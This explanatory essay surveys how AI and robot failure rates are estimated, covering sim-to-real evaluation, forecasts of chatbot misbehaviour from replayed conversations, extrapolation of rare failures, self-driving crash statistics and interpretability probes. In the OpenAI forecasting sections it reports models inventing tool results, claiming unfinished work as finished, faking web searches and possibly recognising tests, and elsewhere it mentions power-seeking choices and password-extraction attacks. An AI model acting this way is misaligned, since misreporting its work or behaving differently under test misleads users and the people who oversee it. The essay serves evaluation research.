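A small number of real trials can turn a biased simulator into a source of valid estimates. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, propose a method called SureSim. The evaluator runs many simulated trials, chooses some of them at random and repeats those with the real robot. The estimate is

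estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials

Suppose a robot's average score is 0.55 with 60 real objects and 0.70 with simulated copies of them. The simulated scores are too high by 0.15 on average. If the average simulated score over those 60 objects and 700 others is 0.66, the estimated average real score is 0.66 − 0.15 = 0.51.

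SureSim puts a confidence interval around this estimate. The interval is valid for any finite number of trials, however large the simulator's error, as long as the scores have known limits and the trials are a random sample of the conditions the evaluator cares about. A poor simulator makes the interval wider.

With enough simulated trials, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the paired differences between real and simulated scores, so simulation helps only if those differences vary less from object to object than the real scores do. A constant error, such as scoring every object 0.3 too low, does no harm because it shifts every difference by the same amount. If the real and simulated scores are equally spread out, simulation helps only if the correlation between them is above one half.

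Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They trained one policy on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, then tested it with the other objects. The score gave partial credit for steps such as grasping the object. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the average width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim required over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to get an interval this narrow from real trials alone.

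The second policy was π0, a general-purpose robot model that the researchers had fine-tuned on seven objects. With objects in any of four starting positions, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.59, and SureSim needed over 20% fewer real trials. The fourth position was harder than the others in simulation and in reality. Without it, the correlation fell to −0.05, so the simulator could not predict which of the remaining trials would go well, and no version of SureSim gave a narrower interval than the real trials alone. More simulated trials would not have helped, because the differences between paired real and simulated scores varied more than the real scores did.

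A correlation measured on one mix of easy and hard conditions may not hold for another. An evaluator can estimate the correlation from a first batch of paired trials before running thousands of simulations.

The experiments did not fully meet the method's assumptions. Simulated copies existed only for the 120 real objects, so the researchers took the additional objects from an online library and removed those with no real counterpart. If the library's objects are easier to grasp, the estimate will be too high, and the paired trials will not correct this error. The guarantee also covers only the distribution of objects that the real sample represents, here mainly toy food and kitchenware.

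*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators to decide how much weight to give each real trial. Before each trial, a set of varied simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the running average. Trials with more confident predictions get more weight. The researchers prove that the weighted average has a lower expected squared error than a plain average exactly when the weights reduce the variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce. The method can work with simulators that do not closely match reality, but the estimate may be biased.

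### Replaying conversations with a new model

A chatbot's setting is easier to copy than a robot's, because much of it is text that the developer already has. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses old conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The method, published in June 2026, has five steps:

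1. Choose random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Write fixed instructions for an automated grader for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
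5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real replies and compare the results.

If the grader flags 25 of 100,000 simulated replies as hateful, for example, the forecast is 25 per 100,000 replies after release. The same grader checks replies after release, so comparing the two rates tests how well the simulation predicts what the grader will flag. The comparison cannot reveal misbehaviour that the grader misses both before and after release.

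The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software, so the forecasts may not apply to those uses.

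For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly kinds of dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results.

The researchers first registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The March forecasts were not significantly better than either of the simpler methods used for comparison.

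### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows five of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished work that it had not | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
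| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The behavior was 21 times as common as predicted.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across releases was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the large errors were all underestimates, which are the dangerous kind. The real rate was more than twice the forecast in five of the 20 categories and less than half the forecast in none.

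The researchers first asked whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test built from real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, which covers only disallowed content. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

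Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content. The prompts produced no extremist replies from any of the models, so they predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. The simulation had no advantage in the other 14 cases, where the changes were smaller. It was right eight times, and Challenging Prompts nine times. Across all categories, including those Challenging Prompts does not cover, the simulation correctly predicted 84% of the larger changes.

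A forecast that nothing will change is harder to beat. In 11 of the 20 categories, simulation estimated GPT-5.4's rate better than repeating GPT-5.2's rate did, but its average score was slightly worse. The score was the negative log-likelihood, which is worse when the forecast gave the real count a lower probability. Large errors for common behaviours affect this score most, so the forecast of 127 for made-up facts was especially harmful to the average. Simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less.

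These results suggest using the simulation mainly to look for large changes, but a developer does not know in advance which rates will change, and a predicted change may be an error in the simulation. For example, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate more than tripled.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction.

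The simulation estimated GPT-5.4's rates better than Challenging Prompts did in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047. However, the researchers corrected mistakes in their comparison figures after seeing the outcomes, which weakens this evidence. The corrections made both simpler methods look better, and the researchers say the result should not count as confirmatory.

The simulation can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have caught it before that release. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and a search of real conversations found none. That conclusion assumes the search finds any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. The evidence that it is sensitive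 enough comes from one fairly common behaviour.

### An imperfect environment or different conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers could separate these causes by running another simulation, in which GPT-5.4 wrote new replies in conversations that users had already had with it.

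real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate with new conversations) × (rate with new conversations / forecast)

The first factor compares real and simulated rates for the same model and mix of conversations, so any difference beyond chance comes from the environment. The second compares simulated replies to new and old conversations, so it measures the effect of the changed mix. Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the simulation with new conversations gives 12, and the real rate is 30. The environment accounts for a factor of 2.5 and the change in conversations for a factor of 1.2, which multiply to 3. The two errors can also cancel. If the new conversations had doubled the rate and the environment had halved it, the forecast would have been exactly right.

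Differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that ran ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. Web pages, files and other things that tools depend on may also have changed since the original conversation.

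This is good news for OpenAI, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But the split also shows that the forecasts have not yet tested the fix. That would require checking whether the largest errors are gone in the next release.

The changed mix of conversations still had some effect. Rates of misbehaviour also varied from week to week for the same model, and for a typical category this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from a long period to cover seasonal changes. They now think the most recent conversations may give better forecasts, although updates to the models' instructions during the period make the comparison less clear.

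### Whether models recognise the simulation

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so the researchers used three methods with GPT-5.2 to measure how often it might be recognising tests. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as real use or a test. One automated monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and another searched for reasoning about how people oversee or assess it.

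| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classified the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning discussed oversight or assessment | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The conventional tests included mathematics problems, programming tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. Many had obvious signs that they were tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The simulated conversations came from real users, so most had no such signs.

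The similar rates in the first two columns are encouraging, but they do not prove that a model cannot tell the simulation from real use. The classifier judged whether each conversation was a test, but it did not have to pick out the simulated conversation from a pair. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 reply to its own earlier conversations, whereas a new model continuing an older model's conversation might detect that the earlier replies do not sound like its own.

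### Simulating the tools

Copying the environment is harder for agents, which may run hundreds of commands during one task. The new model cannot safely act on live systems, because it could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the response that each command would have produced.

They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4. The second model could look at:

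- the original session, including any commands that had failed;
- a copy of the code from the time of the session;
- a database of commands and responses from other sessions;
- network services, in a form that it could read but not change.

The second model could also run commands on the copied code and return the actual output if they needed nothing from outside.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a detector based on GPT-5.4 two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to identify the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The real endings came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5. The researchers had improved the detector's instructions over several rounds, but a stronger detector might still find differences.

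When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, most rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use. For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted more misbehaviour in most categories, but the paper does not compare this prediction with later real use. The close match for GPT-5.4 therefore suggests that the simulated tools are realistic, but does not test the forecast for a new model.

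### Forecasts from public conversations

Because people outside OpenAI do not have its private conversations, the researchers tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share what they wrote.

Forecasts made from 100,000 of these conversations for each of three newer models were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models misbehaved less in real use 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside evaluators also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. When the grader could not read it either, the average error for dishonest and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference may be due to chance.

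In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is precise enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 replies from 1 in 10,000, but not to show that a rate is below a strict limit.

Forecasts based on WildChat were worst for six categories related to tool use and longer tasks, which were rare in 2023. Sheahan and Carroll write that the errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with the average error factor of 3.6 they report for all eight categories of misaligned behaviour, which include these six. A separate measure based on likelihood also showed significantly worse forecasts for the six, so there is stronger evidence that the forecasts were worse than there is for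 how much worse they were.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For 11 of these models, the ranking correlated at 0.973 with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. They had no real conversations from the other companies' users, so they could not check the ranking against actual use. They suggest that both methods may mainly measure common faults, such as making things up, even though Petri is meant to find rarer and more serious ones. GPT-5.4 may also favour other OpenAI models.

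### When the new model can do more

All these forecasts assume that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. If an updated chatbot can make purchases for the first time, users will start to ask for them, and some of the failures that matter most will occur in those conversations. The old conversations contain few such requests because the previous model could not carry them out. Sampling more old conversations would not fix this lack of overlap between the old and new inputs.

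A developer could add made-up purchase requests to the simulation, but would have to guess how often users will make such requests and what they will say. The developer would also need a realistic simulated shop. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which come from successive models in one family, are not evidence that the method can handle a sudden increase in a model's abilities. World events and new products that connect to the chatbot can also change the mix of conversations.

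The simulation generates only the new model's next reply to an old conversation, so it does not show how a user would react to that reply, or whether a small mistake would lead to a larger one later. In early experiments, the researchers found no clear improvement from simulating several turns. The grader also relies partly on the model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty, and would miss more dishonesty if future models reasoned less openly. OpenAI says its experiments cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, so rarer failures need other methods.

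## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

If a company tests a chatbot a million times and sees no failures, the formula for a run without failures gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million. That still allows up to about 300 failures in 100 million uses, even if the uses come from the same distribution as the tests. Simulating the deployment has the same limit, because a million simulated conversations are still only a million tests. If one failure could kill people, the evaluator needs either far more tests or an assumption that links the failures to something more common.

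### What a clean record can show

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the software only just meets this requirement, a single copy would run for about 10^10 hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and it would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

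Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the engineers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd fault to cause a failure. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

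Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely a system is to keep working after a test with no failures. If the failure rate is constant and the evaluator starts with no view about it, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, but only a 0.1% chance of another million. An even chance of another billion requires a billion hours of testing without a failure.

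An evaluator who already thinks well of the software can draw a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion rests mostly on the prior opinion. A good record with earlier products adds only limited support. Even if a development method has met the requirement on all ten previous products, an evaluator who had no view of the method beforehand should give it only an 11/12 probability, or 92%, of succeeding on the eleventh.

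Faster computers have since made some very long tests possible. Butler and Finelli had already calculated that if a system receives one input a day in use and a test takes a tenth of a second per input, the 1.1 million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. Chatbots can also answer many test prompts at once, but someone or something has to judge every answer. In their follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini point out that when simulated tests are plentiful, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the judge of the results can be trusted. A grader that misses half of all failures would halve the measured failure rate, however many tests it scored.

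### Self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers in the United States. The table gives the results at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

| Aim | Deaths (humans: 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
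|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in total. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

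Ten years later, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has a record of about that length. Its cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). The company says they were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) gives the reduction as 82%. These figures imply about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers, which is enough to estimate Waymo's rate to within about 14%.

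The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the human crash rate used as the benchmark. Waymo's figures imply a human rate of 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the national rate of reported injuries that Kalra and Paddock used. A higher benchmark may well be fair, because city streets have more crashes per mile than motorways and many crashes go unreported. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans.

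Deaths are still too rare for a precise comparison. Human drivers at the national rate would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even driving that distance without a death would fall just short of the first figure in the table. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports Waymo's claim of a 95% reduction in serious crashes. Using that figure to predict deaths requires assuming that deaths and serious crashes fall together.

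Waymo collected these miles after deciding to remove the driver, so they could not have informed that decision. They also cover only the roads where the cars drove, and an average may hide differences between cities. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin is an exception. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a reply to Kalra and Paddock on a system-safety mailing list, objects that nobody develops a car without other grounds for confidence, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to them. It acknowledges that strong claims are still hard to prove, because the confidence justified after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence held before it.

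### Extrapolating from near misses

A test records more than success or failure if the evaluator can measure how close each case came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that nearly always produces a refusal may produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger deployment:

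1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output. The evaluator can sample many answers or, for one specific sentence, calculate p from the model's own word probabilities.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, record the survival probability S, the share of prompts that score at least as high.
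4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through the ten points.
5. For a deployment of n prompts, set S to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts, and the highest p is 1% and the tenth highest is 0.01%. If the ten points lie exactly on a line, that line is ln S = −3.32ψ − 11.98.

| One prompt in | Score ψ | Probability p | |
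|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% | measured |
| 10,000 | −0.83 | 10% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.14 | 32% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 56% | forecast |

In this example, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts replaces p with its square root. No test prompt had more than a 1% chance of a harmful answer, but the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is a chance of about one in three. The same line implies that about one prompt in 540,000 would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

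The evaluator can also forecast the chance that the model gives at least one harmful answer when it answers each prompt once. This chance can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. For example, if each of ten thousand prompts has a 0.01% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The straight line is an assumption based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which ln S becomes nearly a straight line at high scores. The scores may not follow this pattern, or 1,000 prompts may be too few to reach the scores where the curve is nearly straight. The forecast also depends on only ten prompts, so a different random sample could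 give a noticeably different line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. In the main experiments, another model wrote prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In other experiments, the researchers gave a model 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) and measured how often it chose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the estimate was off by a factor of ten.

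| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst harmful prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of harmful prompts above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that led to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line did better throughout, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the line underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

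Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword. This takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

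The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the test sets, because the researchers needed to know the true answer. They expect the line to extend to billions of prompts but did not test this. They drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, and warn that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model.

### Training a model to fail predictably

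A line through the top ten scores cannot account for a dangerous kind of prompt that is missing from the test set. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that forecasts could also be too low on real prompts. They took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried.

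The forecast error has three parts. The first comes from chance in which prompts end up in the test set, and it tends to make a forecast from ten scores slightly too high. The second arises because the true scores may curve away from the line in either direction. The third arises when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low. No forecaster can remove this third error if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecaster.

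One training method repeatedly splits a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large mock deployment. It uses the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the mock deployment, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. Without restrictions, this can make the model more dangerous, because a model that fails everywhere is easy to forecast. In one unrestricted run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that works by raising a prompt's risk score.

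In the main language experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Training with the method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction to the forecast, alone or combined, reduced it by a factor of less than six. In a second experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping on traps. The method reduced the error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from simply training the agent to perform well. With a statistical correction added to each, the factors were 52 for the method and 26 for simple performance training.

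Part of the improvement in forecasts comes from compressing the scores into a narrower range, which reduces the error without making the line fit better. When Schwarzer and Niekum corrected for this effect on a harder version of the password game, the main method made the forecast worse. They treat the corrected measure as a diagnostic because there are other ways to make the correction. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 4.4, or 3.5 after the correction. On the toxic prompts, this version improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets. None of the trained models had more than 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models.

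### When deployment brings other kinds of prompt

In another experiment with the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families. Before training, this shift raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same split reduced the error by a factor of 58.7, close to the 60.6 without the shift, but the remaining error was still larger because it had started higher.

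A shift adds another term to the forecast error:

shift term = score that one test-distribution prompt in n exceeds − score that one deployment prompt in n exceeds

If deployment is riskier at that level, the term is negative and the forecast tends to be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large even when the distributions are almost identical by two common measures. For example, suppose the distributions match except that two in every million deployment prompts are a new attack that nearly always works. The total variation distance is at most 0.000002, so even in the worst case the average failure rate rises by no more than that. But a deployment of a million prompts has an 86% chance of including the attack at least once.

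It would be more useful to know a limit on how much more common the riskiest prompts become in deployment. If prompts above any high score are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test distribution, the evaluator can allow for this by forecasting for a deployment ten times as large. In the numerical example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 32% to 56%. The forecast is still not a guaranteed upper bound, and someone has to justify the factor of ten.

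The researchers got the good result under a shift they had anticipated. They trained the model on samples of the kinds of prompt it later received in deployment, and they say the experiment does not test an unanticipated shift. A developer could prepare a model this way for known families of attack, but the result is not evidence about families that attackers have not yet invented.

### Testing risky cases on purpose

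Evaluators can also search for rare failures. They may quickly find some prompts that break a model, but the number they find does not show how often such failures occur in use. Evaluators can estimate that rate with importance sampling. They test risky cases far more often than they occur in use, then weight each result by the case's frequency in the target setting divided by its frequency in the test, as in the correction for covariate shift.

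Suppose one request in 100,000 is of a risky kind, the model fails on 10% of these, and it never fails on anything else. The true failure rate is then one in a million, so 10,000 random tests would almost certainly find no failures. If the evaluator instead makes half of the 10,000 tests risky requests, about 500 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimated rate is 500 × 0.00002/10,000, or one in a million. The 95% margin of error is about 8% of that estimate. Random testing would need about 550 million requests to be as precise.

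Schwarzer and Niekum accept that importance sampling can be accurate but object that it requires deliberately causing many failures, which may be dangerous even in a test if the failures are severe. For example, an agent with access to real systems could do serious damage.

To set the weights, the evaluator also has to know how common risky requests are in the target setting. If a working attack spreads online and risky requests rise to one in 1,000, the true failure rate becomes one in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate. The test would still produce the same 500 failures. More tests with the old weights would only narrow the uncertainty range around the wrong estimate, but an evaluator who learns the new frequency can correct the weights without further testing.

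The method helps only with risks the evaluator thought to sample. Suppose the model also always fails on a second kind of request, again one in 100,000, that the evaluator doesn't know about. The true failure rate is then 11 per million. There is about a 95% chance that none of the 5,000 ordinary tests includes this kind of request, in which case the estimate stays at one per million. If exactly one such request appears, its failure has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 201 per million.

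## Evidence from inside the model

Models with the same test results can behave differently in other settings, and tests of risky cases cover only the risks that someone thought of. An evaluator can also look at how a model computes its answers. This may show which of several equally accurate rules the model learned, and so how it will treat inputs that nobody has collected yet.

Suppose two neural networks learn from scans at the first hospital, where a technician stamps a mark on every scan that shows a shadow. Network A labels patients ill if there is a shadow, and network B if there is a mark. On that hospital's scans they always agree, and both have a 12% error rate. The new hospital does not stamp its scans. Under label shift, A's error rate there is 15%, but B labels everyone healthy and is wrong about half the patients. An evaluator who could see that B relies on the mark would expect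 it to do badly at the new hospital, even before receiving any scans from there.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

Researchers often use a probe to look for information inside a model. A probe is a simple formula that predicts the information from the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Network B's activations might contain information about the shadow as well as the mark. A probe for the shadow would then work on both networks, even though B's answers don't depend on the shadow.

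Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, measured this difference in models that predict the next state of a physical system. Their probes looked for a conserved quantity, which stays constant as the system moves, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum. To find out whether a model uses the quantity, they intervene in its calculation:

1. Fit a probe for the quantity. Its weights give a direction u in the space of activations.
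2. Run the model on one case and on a second case, the donor, and record the activations h and h′.
3. Replace the first case's value along u with the donor's, leaving everything else alone. The new activations are h + (u·h′ − u·h)u.
4. Let the model finish its calculation. Over many pairs, measure the correlation between the change in the output and the difference in the quantity.

A correlation near 1 means the output follows the transplanted value, and one near 0 means it does not. As a check, swaps along a random direction should have no effect.

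For a pendulum model, the probe recovered the energy almost perfectly, but the correlation was −0.01. Position and speed already determine the next state, so the model did not need the energy to predict it. In Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter fluid-flow model that another group had trained, the probe accounted for 92% of the variation in kinetic energy, but the correlation was only 0.06.

They then compared twelve models on a task with a spurious shortcut. A probe recovered the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve, but out of distribution, six had an accuracy of 14% and the other six got everything right. The score from the intervention was about −0.13 for the models that failed and +0.66 for those that succeeded, and its correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.97.

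The result is unlikely to be due to chance, because a score unrelated to accuracy would put all six failures at the bottom only once in 924 times. But the models formed two distinct groups, so the high correlation is little evidence of how the score would grade models in between. If the six successful models were random draws from a larger population, the formula for a run without failures would still allow up to 39% of models with such scores to fail. The models were also all for one controlled task, as Liao and Cao acknowledge.

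The score can also understate how much a model uses a quantity. It is the correlation for an output that requires the quantity minus the correlation for next-state prediction, so a model that used the quantity to predict the next state would score lower. The intervention can miss a quantity that a network stores in several places, because it overwrites only one copy. In pendulum networks trained to output an energy-related value, the correlation fell from 0.70 with 16 hidden units to 0.19 with 64, while the probe worked equally well on both. A low score for a much larger model would therefore be hard to interpret.

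### Predicting which rule a model learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. Both accept "(())" and reject "((()", but only the counting rule accepts "())(". To find out which rule each model had learned, the researchers tested it on 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of each bracket but did not nest properly.

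They tried to predict the result from training-distribution strings alone by examining the models' attention heads, the components that control how much each position in a string draws on the others. They looked for heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The method missed about a third of the models that mostly followed the rule.

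The researchers also tested the predictor on models they had not used to fit it. The table gives the AUROC for telling nesting models from the others.

| Basis of the prediction | Similar models seen before | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

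Weight decay is a training option that discourages large weights. A developer who had already trained many similar models could predict the rule best from the training options, without looking inside the model. The internal evidence was more useful for an unfamiliar combination of options, where predictions from the options alone were little better than guesses.

A second experiment used 79 language models that turned statements into questions. For "My cat who doesn't bark does purr", a model that has learned the grammatical rule moves "does" to the front, while one that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb moves "doesn't". The published figures imply that 45 of the 59 models with a relevant attention head followed the grammatical rule, as did 8 of the 20 without one. Predicting a model's rule from whether it had such a head would have been right for 72% of the models, compared with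 67% for assuming that every model followed the grammatical rule.

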